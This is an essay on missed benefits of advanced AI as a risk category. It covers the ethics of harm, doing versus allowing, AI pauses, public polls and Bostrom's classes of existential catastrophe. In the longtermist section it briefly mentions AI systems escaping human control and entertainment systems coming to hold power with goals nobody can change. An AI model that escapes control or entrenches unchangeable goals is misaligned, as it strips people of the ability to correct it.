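# Foregone benefits from advanced AI as a category of risk

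## What a foregone benefit is and how AI benefits can be missed

Foregone benefits from advanced AI are goods, such as cures, higher incomes, cleaner energy and faster science, that people would have received if someone had developed, released or used the technology differently. Some philosophers, economists and policymakers treat losing or delaying these benefits as a risk to manage alongside accidents and misuse. Others agree that the loss is real but doubt that it should be called a risk, or that it should weigh much against the technology's dangers.

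In a hypothetical case, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves, dies in January 2031. In January 2032, a drug that would have stopped her disease reaches hospitals. An AI system designed the drug, and the company behind the system had paused work on it for eighteen months to test it for dangerous abilities. Without the pause, the drug would have come out in July 2030, while she was still alive.

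The years of life she lost are a *foregone benefit*, a good that people would have received under an available alternative course of action but do not receive under the one taken. If nobody could have brought the drug forward, no such alternative was available, and her death was a misfortune but did not involve a foregone benefit.

In economics, the *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by making it. Suppose the company could have spent those eighteen months on the ALS drug or on a malaria vaccine, but had the staff for only one. Patients with either disease missed a possible benefit, but the opportunity cost of the pause is only the value of the more valuable project, because the company could never have delivered both. Adding up everything the same engineers might have done can easily give an enormous total that the company could never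 have achieved.

Both ideas need a *counterfactual baseline*, the course of events with which we compare what happened to measure a gain or loss. If the drug would otherwise have come out in July 2030, the pause deprived the woman of perhaps thirty years of life. If an understaffed regulator would not have approved the drug until July 2031 whatever the company did, she would have died either way and the pause did not harm her, though it still harmed the patients who died in the six months after that. If the baseline is a world without AI, the drug never exists, so nobody has lost anything and everyone who takes it from 2032 onwards has gained.

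Researchers already use AI for the early stages of such work. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and has sped up drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) described researchers using AI to find markers of ALS, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease and to predict how patients will respond to treatment.

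### Five ways to miss a benefit

Some benefits are missed because nobody builds the technology. A tool that helps village health workers recognise symptoms needs data in the villagers' language, and if that language has few speakers and little funding, no one may ever collect the data. The United Nations advisory body cited an analysis of grants, mostly from US foundations, for AI projects that serve the UN's development goals. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 percent of that money went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. The figure gives some indication of where tools are missing, but it can't be used to identify any particular one, because there is no record of tools that were never built.

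A benefit can also arrive late, as the ALS drug did. Most causes of delay are mundane, such as slow trials and short budgets, but some delay is deliberate. The United Nations scientific panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. These restrictions delay any benefits the models would have for outsiders, as well as the harm.

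Another way to miss benefits is *underuse*, the failure to apply an existing AI system where it would do more good than harm. Radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier, so a hospital that has a licence for good screening software but leaves it switched off is underusing it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi blames much underuse on "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns, or excessive reaction." In a symposium on Floridi's work in Syndicate, an online forum for scholars, the legal theorist Ugo Pagallo treats the result as an opportunity cost, which he thinks may reach 1 to 2 percent of GDP in Italian health care alone. Declining to use AI is underuse only when using it would have been better on balance, however. Although chatbots save doctors time on paperwork, they also produce fluent falsehoods, so a hospital may be right not to let one make diagnoses.

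The benefits of AI may reach only some people. The UN panel reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but adoption is far lower in the global South than in the North. Benefits also depend on more than access. A clinic with clean records, trained staff and a reliable connection will get far more from the same software than a clinic without them.

Finally, people can use a working technology for poor purposes. The advisory body's members worried about systems that generate an endless feed of video to suit each viewer's tastes, and about the isolation and addiction that might follow. Those would be ordinary harms, separate from the foregone benefit, which is whatever the same chips and engineers would have produced in their best alternative use, perhaps screening molecules for the ALS drug. Even a harmless use can therefore be wasteful if those resources could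 have done more good elsewhere.

Some of these losses are permanent for a person but not for a society. A hospital can switch its software on next year, and a country can catch up. AlphaFold's predictions had over 2 million users when the advisory body wrote in 2024 and over 3 million by the panel's report in 2026, so about a million more researchers are now using a resource that was already available. Nothing that happens later can undo the loss for the woman with ALS or the patient whose tumour the radiologist missed.

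For a society, only the case in which nobody ever builds the technology is permanent by definition, and even that is hard to recognise, because the technology could still be built later. The other four can become permanent if something prevents them from changing. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, uses the term *lock-in* for certain features of society persisting for an extremely long time, so that even a small early gain or loss grows with its duration. An unequal distribution of AI's benefits, once locked in, would do far more harm than the same inequality lasting a decade. In the extreme case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts humanity's permanent failure to develop its technology as an existential risk, even if everyone survives.

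### Where missed benefits sit among AI risks

People who study AI risk usually sort it by cause. Misuse and accidents were already the standard categories when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* for adding a third, structural risk. Misuse is using AI unethically, in the clearest cases with malice, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

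Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives in ways that can lead to harm, even if the technology works as designed and nobody intends harm. One example is the European railway system before 1914. On a prominent but disputed reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and leaders who believed they were acting in defence ended up in a general war.

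Misuse, accidents and structural risks differ in what change would have removed the danger. Changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access would have prevented misuse. A more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have prevented an accident. Changing any one person's behaviour would leave a structural risk about the same.

In real cases, these causes are mixed. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit.

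Missed benefits fit this scheme badly because each of its categories starts from a harm that AI helps to cause, whereas a missed benefit, such as a drug that nobody designs, is a good that never comes about. There is some overlap. Using AI for poor ends shades into misuse. A well-publicised misdiagnosis is an accident that may frighten hospitals away from software that saves lives on balance, although those lives are then lost because of the reaction to the accident.

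Structural risk is the existing category closest to foregone benefits. If a bolder manager replaced a nervous one at a single hospital, most clinics would still lack the data, staff and payment rules they need to use AI. Underuse is therefore often structural, in that changing one person's behavior wouldn't prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the structural perspective "opens up a new category for thinking about potential benefits", but they gave the idea only that sentence and left it for others to explore.

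The ALS case does not fit even there, because a single company's decision caused the delay and a different decision would have changed the outcome. Yet the company was neither malicious nor careless. It paused out of caution, which is the usual remedy under the accident perspective. Anyone who treats missed benefits as just another kind of AI risk will tend to overlook that the remedy for accidents caused the loss in this case.

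Even people who set out to include missed benefits can overlook them. The United Nations advisory body used the term "missed uses" for failures to take advantage of AI's benefits, or to share them, because of a lack of trust, weak capacity or ineffective governance. It also listed "underuse of AI" under the economy in its table of AI-related risks. But when it polled 348 experts in 68 countries in May 2024, it left underuse out of the list of fourteen risk areas, which it had based on the same categorisation. The poll asked about harms "resulting from AI", a wording that seems to leave no room for missing benefits.

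The European Parliament has used stronger language, describing the underuse of AI as a major threat in a public explainer from September 2020, which circulated in English as WiredGov's *Artificial intelligence* (2020). The Dutch version of April 2025, the European Parliament's *Artificiële intelligentie* (2025), keeps that description and lists underuse first among the threats, ahead of liability, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses.

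The European Parliament says that underusing AI leads to poor execution of programmes such as the EU's Green Deal, a lost competitive edge over other regions, economic stagnation and fewer opportunities for citizens. It attributes underuse to mistrust of AI among the public and businesses, weak infrastructure, lack of initiative, low investment and fragmented digital markets, which matter because AI systems learn from data. It also considers overuse a problem, such as applying AI to unsuitable tasks, and says the EU's AI Act is meant to address both underuse and overuse.

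This is public communication, not a resolution, and the Parliament does not estimate how likely or how large the loss would be. It also does not distinguish between two kinds of loss. A citizen who gets worse public services because an agency ignored a useful tool has missed a benefit. When Europe loses its competitive edge to another region, much of the benefit still exists but goes to someone else. A European legislature has good reason to care about both, but a count of the benefits humanity as a whole forgoes should leave out most of what moves from one region to another.

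On 3 May 2022, the European Parliament formally backed this general concern by approving a report by the German member Axel Voss, with 495 votes for, 34 against and 102 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*, the report described how the EU could close its gap in AI by 2030, while insisting on a balance with fundamental rights.

### Cost, risk and priority

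Someone who calls a missed benefit a "major threat" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that missed benefits are a *loss*. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if an available alternative would have given people something good, its absence should be counted. The claim holds even when the choice was right. Measured against the first baseline, the company's pause led to the woman's death, but pausing may still have been the best decision anyone could have made.

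Calling a missed benefit a *risk* implies a chance of something bad. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a pause in AI development has a 30 percent chance of delaying by a year a drug that would prevent those deaths. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10,000, or 3,000 lives. "Risk" is a slightly odd name for a loss that is close to certain, as when a health service switches off screening software that is known to work. A deeper doubt is whether failing to receive a good thing is bad in the way that an injury is.

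The third claim is that missed benefits deserve *priority* over other risks. Nothing said so far supports it, because priority also depends on how much the delay reduces those other risks. Suppose the pause also lowers the chance of an accident that would kill 10 million people. If it lowers that chance by one in a thousand, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which easily justifies losing 3,000 to the delay. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, the loss and the risk from delay are the same, but the pause saves only 1,000 lives in expectation, and the company should not have paused.

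Much of the public argument over the pace of AI is about this third claim, though it often sounds like an argument about the first. The Global Priorities Institute researchers describe three camps: those who would pause until people understand the dangers better, those who doubt that pauses help and would continue with more attention to safety, and accelerationists, who want rapid progress to get the benefits as soon as possible. All three camps can agree that more people die if those benefits are delayed.

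Official calls for speed tend not to compare the losses from underusing AI with the risks of deploying it quickly. In January 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, called in its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) for "swift, concrete action" to accelerate the deployment of AI, especially in smaller firms. It also urged Europe to compete on reliability and trustworthiness. The call for speed is a claim about what to do first, and it needs figures for both the losses and the risks. Figures for underuse barely exist, and Floridi, in his reply to Pagallo, asks for methods of measuring its impact across sectors, including hidden costs.

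Any such comparison also depends on whose welfare counts. On the simplest *person-affecting view*, only the welfare of people who already exist counts. Other versions add people who will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of everyone who might ever exist counts, including people whose existence depends on our choice. The two views agree about the woman with ALS. They differ on how bad extinction would be, because it would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent all later generations, whose welfare counts only on the impersonal view.

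Suppose the pause lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 existing lives in expectation, fewer than the 3,000 lost to the delay, so on the person-affecting view the company should press on. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, ten more people will live for each one alive today. The pause then saves 8,800 lives in expectation on the impersonal view, so the company should pause. Either view can support pausing or pressing on, depending on how much the pause reduces the risk. If it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 existing lives in expectation, and the company should pause on both views.

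## Whether missing a benefit is a harm

People who say that a pause would harm patients, and not merely fail to help them, reason that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Blocking or delaying a cure does this to people who die of a disease they would have survived, so on this view it harms them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject either the definition of harm or the factual claim about cures. The argument came up in February 2026 in an online discussion of a paper by Nick Bostrom about when to launch superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One commenter wrote that if they got cancer and somebody stopped the cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed them, even if everyone else preferred to call the loss a foregone benefit. Another replied that this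 holds only if developing the cure doesn't make other people much worse off, and that most of the debate about AI is about whether it would.

The answer is a good point about policy, but it leaves the argument standing, since the right decision can still cost a patient's life.

Another objection in the same discussion concerned the definition of harm. The objector argued that patients sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding a cure or the agency that turned down the grant. The defender of the argument replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has surely harmed the patient. The objector agreed, but pointed out that a surgeon who walks out halfway through also harms the patient, without using force. The objector later granted that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, and kept only the claim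 that the disease is responsible, not the people who slowed research.

The dispute over whether missing a benefit is a harm is about the burden of proof. Most people demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to prevent harm, so opponents of a pause in AI development gain an advantage if they can describe it as harmful, before anyone has compared the likely outcomes of pausing and continuing.

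The factual premise that a pause in AI would leave many people worse off is also open to doubt. Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that superhuman AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and might cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees in a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She argues that data on cancer are finite and come from experiments and clinical trials, which can't run at the speed of a computer, and that researchers can't ethically experiment on patients at will. But she is also certain that AI will contribute to a cure. Her doubts suggest that the number of people a pause would leave worse off is smaller and harder to estimate, but not zero, so whether a pause harms people still depends mostly on how harm is defined.

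### The counterfactual account and its rivals

The definition in the argument is a loose version of what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a stricter version, on which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one that leaves out the event and otherwise differs from the real world as little as possible. The word "overall" is needed because one event can do someone both harm and good. Chemotherapy makes a patient sick, but if it saves the patient's life it isn't harmful overall.

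On this account, the company's pause did not harm the woman with ALS if a regulator's backlog would have held the drug back past her death anyway. By the same reasoning, the backlog didn't harm her if the pause alone would have held the drug back that long. If both are true, the account implies that neither delay harmed her, even though she died because of delays that people could have avoided.

This is an example of the preemption problem, in which a backup cause would have produced the same result. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that the problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the account, and perhaps the whole notion of harm. Immerman instead compares what an agent did with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This works well for cases involving assassins, but it is awkward to apply to AI because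 a company that pauses can naturally be described as doing nothing.

Gifts, however, pose the standard difficulty for the counterfactual account. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin by keeping them. Bradley finds this implausible, since failing to benefit people isn't the same as harming them. If it were, we would constantly be harming one another by not giving presents.

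Hanna replies that the account doesn't have such a sweeping implication. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision is probably one where the idea never occurred to Batman, and Robin doesn't get the car there either. The golf clubs are different because Batman fully intended to hand them over. Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin, though only a little. The Joker harmed Robin by preventing a benefit, and did so only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must have been harmful too. Preventing a benefit can be a grave harm when more is at stake, as when someone steals medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it.

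This gives some support to those who call a pause harmful, but Hanna also separates the size of a harm from its moral importance. Talking a rich man out of giving Robin a fortune may do Robin a large harm, because it leaves him much worse off than he would have been. It doesn't follow that the rich man had a strong reason to give him the money. Similarly, a pause in AI that delays a cure harms patients on the counterfactual account, but that doesn't establish how strong a reason anyone has to avoid the pause. Hanna also warns that people are more willing to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong, and this probably happens on both sides of the argument over AI.

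Rival accounts give different answers. On a *historical* account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before it, so a country that misses an AI boom but stays as rich as it was has suffered no harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this view in 1990 but later rejected it, according to Rabenberg's *Harm*. A newer paper, *What it means for an event to harm*, combines a historical baseline with a causal test, so that an event harms people by causing them to suffer harm. The paper also assumes that causing something takes more than making a difference to whether it happens. The woman with ALS got worse, but on that assumption, showing that she would have lived without the pause isn't enough to show that the pause caused her decline. But the disease also kills the patient whose medicine the thief stole, and an account implying that the thief did no harm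 would be hard to believe.

Seana Shiffrin drops the comparison. As Rabenberg describes her view, a harm is a condition so alien to a person that it clashes severely with their will. Dying of ALS is such a condition, but earning less than one might have after an AI boom usually isn't. This seems to me the most useful of the rival accounts for sorting foregone benefits, because it separates missed cures from missed income. It doesn't settle who, if anyone, is responsible for a missed cure.

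Alastair Norcross would say it is a mistake to look for a verdict on whether an act harms someone. As Eggleston explains Norcross's view in *Some Acts Really Harm*, we can say only that an act is worse for someone than one named alternative and better than another. On this view, the late release of the ALS drug was worse for patients than an earlier release and better than none, and there is no further fact about whether it harmed them. Eggleston defends the ordinary practice of saying that an act harms someone without naming an alternative. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps this practice but restricts the comparison to relevant alternatives. If the company could never have released a safe drug in July 2030, it makes little sense to compare the pause with a release then.

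### Doing harm, allowing it and blocking a rescue

Even if a missed cure is a harm, it may matter whether somebody did the harm or allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces one defence of the distinction to Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn, who held that our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to be helped. Quinn argued that if other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body wouldn't really be yours. The claim is that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but an unjustified failure to save someone can be just as bad as an unjustified killing.

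When people blame supporters of a pause for deaths, they often say the supporters are letting people die. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) disputes the accusation that, if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die." But stopping other people's work on a cure isn't a simple case of letting die. Someone who cuts a rope that another person has thrown to a drowning man has prevented a rescue, rather than merely failing to attempt one.

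Philosophers disagree about whether removing a rope or safety net does harm or only allows it. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count all such cases as doing harm, Samuel Rickless counts them all as allowing it, and Jeff McMahan thinks it depends on the details. If a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and an enemy of the jumper takes the net away, the enemy seems to have killed the jumper. But if a doctor takes a patient off a respirator to save five others, the doctor seems only to have let the patient die.

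Under McMahan's test, someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they provided it themselves and it either needs their continued effort or isn't working yet. Matthew Hanser instead puts these cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than letting people die, but is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who withholds them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid preventing a rescue than to avoid letting someone die, but less than to avoid killing someone.

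Some critics suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing comes from the way people describe outcomes. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when it was described as 400 people dying. Calling the same loss a "foregone benefit" or a "death from delay" could easily change people's judgments in the same way. Lobel's *The Law of AI for Good* lists the tendency to give risks more weight than gains among the fallacies of AI policy, and argues that regulators neglect what people lose when AI is not adopted.

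Frances Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is rushing five people to hospital for anti-venom and can get there in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. It seems wrong to drive on, even though the five will die if the driver stops. If so, the distinction can't come only from calling some deaths losses and others missed gains.

### Four decisions that stop a cure

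Suppose a regulator blocks a finished drug that works. On the counterfactual account, the decision harms every patient who would have taken the drug and lived. On McMahan's test, the regulator has done harm and not merely allowed it, because it didn't provide the drug. Hanser would say the regulator prevented people from being saved, which is worse here than failing to help them because the drug belongs to the company. The regulator looks rather like the medicine thief, except that it may have had good evidence that the drug was dangerous. In a country where new drugs need approval, the regulator could also block the drug by leaving the application unopened. It would still seem responsible, since its own rule keeps the drug off the market.

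A state that bans research also stops other people from attempting a rescue. But no drug exists yet, and the research might have failed. If it had a 5 percent chance of leading to a drug that would save 10,000 people, the expected loss from the ban is 500 lives, although most likely nobody dies because of it. It is also unclear whether patients had a claim on a discovery nobody had made. Timothy Hall thinks that the morality of denying people resources depends largely on who has a right to them. In the February discussion, the objector argued that people have no right to the fruits of a scientist's labour unless public money has already paid for it. On that view, the ban may wrong the researchers more clearly than the patients, even though the patients suffer most of the loss.

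A firm that chooses not to build anything has the strongest case that it harmed nobody. If its managers discussed a cancer drug project at one meeting and dropped it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the project never came up and patients still got no drug. If they had hired the staff and bought the chips before cancelling, Hanna's reasoning suggests that cancelling did harm the patients who would have received the drug, though this would still be a case of allowing harm. McMahan gives a similar example, in which someone learns that their accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of their income to save people in a poor village. By phoning to stop the payment, the client lets the villagers die but does not kill them.

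In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because the model could defeat cybersecurity, and gave it only to selected corporations so they could prepare defences, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Anthropic had built the model itself and the public wasn't using it yet, so on McMahan's test the company merely allowed any harm that came from the delay.

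Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is a less clear case. Pierson recounts that the company at first blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared people would use it to develop bioweapons. This left Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A couple of days later, the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. People had already begun to use Fable 5, but it was Anthropic's own product and needed the company to keep running it. Under McMahan's test, Anthropic's conduct therefore still counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. The government had not provided the model, so its order was closer to taking away someone else's net. A cancer researcher who could go back to an older model was no worse off than before Fable 5 came out, but was worse off than with an unrestricted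 version of it.

A patient could die in the same way after any of these decisions. If the distinction between doing and allowing matters, a government that blocks AI needs a stronger reason than a company that holds back its own, but it may well have one. Someone who stops Kamm's driver from running over the person in the road leaves five people without anti-venom, but does nothing wrong. If developing AI endangers bystanders, a state that halts it is more like the person who stops the driver than like the enemy who removes the net. The strength of that comparison depends on how large the danger is, since nobody knows for certain that AI would harm bystanders.

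### Catastrophe and delay

People who live through a delay also still get the cures and higher incomes later, whereas in a catastrophe that kills everyone, they would lose both their lives and those benefits. This difference holds even if we count only people alive today. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an online essay that opposes slowing AI for the sake of the far future, still describes the replacement of humanity by AI as an "absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive.

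The reply is that a delay is just as final for those who die during it. Suppose that launching an advanced AI system now has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that waiting a year would remove the danger, and that the system would otherwise end death from disease and old age. An 80-year-old with a 6 percent chance of dying within the year is safer if the launch goes ahead. A 25-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance of dying within the year faces ten times that risk from the launch. Bostrom has modelled this kind of trade-off in detail for people alive today.

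The asymmetry holds for humanity as a group, and for most young people, but not for somebody who is about to die. It also holds only if people would end the delay when they had good reason to. The 80-year-old's case for haste weakens if there are other ways to get the cure. A reader responding to *The costs of caution*, an online essay about AI, accepted that some people would miss a treatment that arrived a few years too late, but argued that a middle course between full speed and a complete stop could still deliver cures for diseases such as cancer. Pierson likewise thinks researchers have yet to take full advantage of the AI they already have.

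### Accepting risk on behalf of others

The 80-year-old can't take the gamble alone, because launching a dangerous AI system also risks the lives of people who would rather have waited. A patient who tries an experimental drug, by contrast, mostly risks their own life.

Pierson has more reason than most to want AI to advance quickly. She carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40, she had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the essay, and her mother developed breast cancer at 45. She still hopes for delays, because she thinks society is moving too fast to make sure that AI's wider effects are good. According to AI Brief's summary, *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she is willing to wait longer for medical gains if that gives society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance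 and war.

Pierson's essay is good evidence that a person can have much to gain from faster medical progress and still prefer caution. But she can accept a higher risk of cancer only for herself. Another woman with the same mutation might want the cure as soon as possible, and a pause would expose her to that risk without her agreement. If decisions about the pace of AI needed everyone's consent, neither pausing nor continuing would be allowed.

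Consent favours a pause only if endangering people requires their agreement and failing to rescue them doesn't. On Quinn's view this is generally so, because the 25-year-old has a right against interference and the 80-year-old has only a weaker right to help. But that right can't be an absolute veto, since ordinary driving puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. Societies usually leave decisions about such shared risks to governments, which people can at least vote out. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the human future, which is a fair question even if the companies are right about the benefits.

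Polls give some idea of what the public would choose. In a survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said too fast. Among all respondents, 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

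The result doesn't seem to be a fluke. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent said too quickly, only 2 percent said too slowly, and 16 percent were unsure.

These figures make it hard for developers to claim that the American public has tacitly accepted the risks of the current pace. They are weaker evidence that the public would accept the benefits lost by slowing down, because people asked about pace aren't being asked how many years they would wait for a cancer drug. Some people may also say "too fast" because they worry about jobs rather than catastrophe. A majority of Americans also can't consent for the 8 percent who want AI to move faster, some of whom may be ill, or for people in other countries, who would share both the risks and the delay.

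## Permanent loss of potential as an existential risk

When a cure arrives late, some patients die who would have lived, but everyone who falls ill afterwards still benefits. If it never arrives, every later generation goes without it too. Standard definitions of existential risk cover some permanent losses of this kind, so people who worry about extinction already have a reason to worry about certain missed benefits.

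### How the definitions cover missed benefits

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an endurable harm, such as a stolen car or a national recession, or at least find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them permanently. Terminal harms range in scope from a fatal car crash, which affects one person, to genocide, which affects a people, to an existential catastrophe, which affects all of humanity.

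This scheme included missed benefits from the start. Bostrom used "crunch" for an outcome in which human life continues but people never develop into what he called posthumanity, a civilisation with far greater capacities than ours. One of his examples was a misguided world government that stops technological progress.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced posthumanity with *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. On the paper's definition, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or if it suffers a drastic loss of potential that can never be reversed. The paper divides such catastrophes into four classes.

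| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | *Unrecovered collapse*: civilisation loses its capabilities and never regains them. *Plateauing*: progress levels off far below maturity. *Recurrent collapse*: civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle |
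| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is badly flawed and beyond repair | *Unconsummated realisation*: people have mature technology but fail to put it to good use. *Ephemeral realisation*: things go well at first but can't last |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | None |

A world that never builds advanced AI would most naturally count as plateauing. Flawed realisation covers worlds that build the technology but waste it. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace humans, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy its wealth.

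Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord divides these catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. People might even choose the dystopia, as in Ord's example of a world that renounces all further technological progress and is left defenceless against an eventual natural disaster.

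### Permanent and drastic

A missed AI benefit counts as an existential catastrophe only if humanity as a whole loses it permanently and the loss is drastic, meaning that it removes most of the future's potential value. There is no agreed threshold for "drastic." A permanent loss of 1 percent of humanity's potential might be enormous in absolute terms, but it would be odd to call it existential.

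An existential *risk* requires only a chance of such a loss. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk. Similarly, a pause in AI development could carry an existential risk even if it later ended on schedule.

A pause that actually ends after ten years isn't an existential catastrophe, however many people die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 620 million over ten years, though AI could not have saved all of them. The 2002 paper classed even a global dark age, or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. It also warned that calling a risk endurable doesn't make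 it acceptable.

If a ban on advanced AI lasts forever, the loss is permanent by definition, but whether it is drastic depends on how much humanity could achieve without advanced AI. A treaty with no expiry date could still end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

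Suppose people build superintelligence and use it only to produce entertainment. They waste a great deal, but humanity's potential is intact if their grandchildren can put it to better use. Ord suggests that a simple way to measure that potential is by the value of the best future still open to us. On this measure, trivial uses of AI reduce our potential only if they close off better ones. They could do so, resulting in an unconsummated realisation, if, say, the systems that supply the entertainment also came to hold power and nobody could change their goals.

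Benefits confined to one country are harder to classify. A country with superintelligence might cure its people's diseases, settle other planets and achieve much of what humanity could have achieved, while everyone else stayed poor. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, permanent exclusion could be terminal for the excluded peoples, as permanent enslavement would be, without being existential. Someone who thinks this unequal future is worth only a small fraction of a just one could still call it a flawed realisation. If the country shared the technology after thirty years, the exclusion would be a serious injustice but not an existential catastrophe on either view.

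Most everyday underuse of AI is far from an existential risk, because the hospitals and countries affected can still catch up. Underuse may be a major threat to Europe, as the European Parliament says, but the rest of humanity could continue to progress even if Europe declined permanently.

### The longtermist argument against stagnation

Longtermists think that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people today can affect the long-run future. Their writing about AI has concentrated on misuse, social disruption and systems that escape human control. Some now argue that failing to develop advanced AI at all belongs among these concerns, without denying the other dangers.

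They first claim that we ought to realise as much of the future's potential value as we can, not merely survive. They then argue that the best futures, in which people have mastered biology, ended scarcity and settled other star systems, are practically out of reach without AI that can plan and act strategically. A civilisation that never built such AI might survive for a long time, but it would stagnate, achieve almost none of what was possible and remain exposed to asteroids and ecological disasters. Never building advanced AI would therefore be a loss on a scale comparable to extinction.

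Whether permanent stagnation is about as bad as extinction depends on how much of humanity's potential a stagnant civilisation could realise. Suppose that a good future realises 50 percent of that potential and extinction realises none. If stagnation realises 0.0000001 percent, the loss is almost exactly as bad as extinction. But if a stagnant civilisation could realise 20 percent, the loss would be 30 percentage points instead of 50, and avoiding extinction would clearly matter more.

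The tiny figure comes from comparing life on one planet with life across many star systems. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live over the next million years. That is far fewer than an interstellar civilisation could contain, but it is a very large number of lives to treat as roughly zero.

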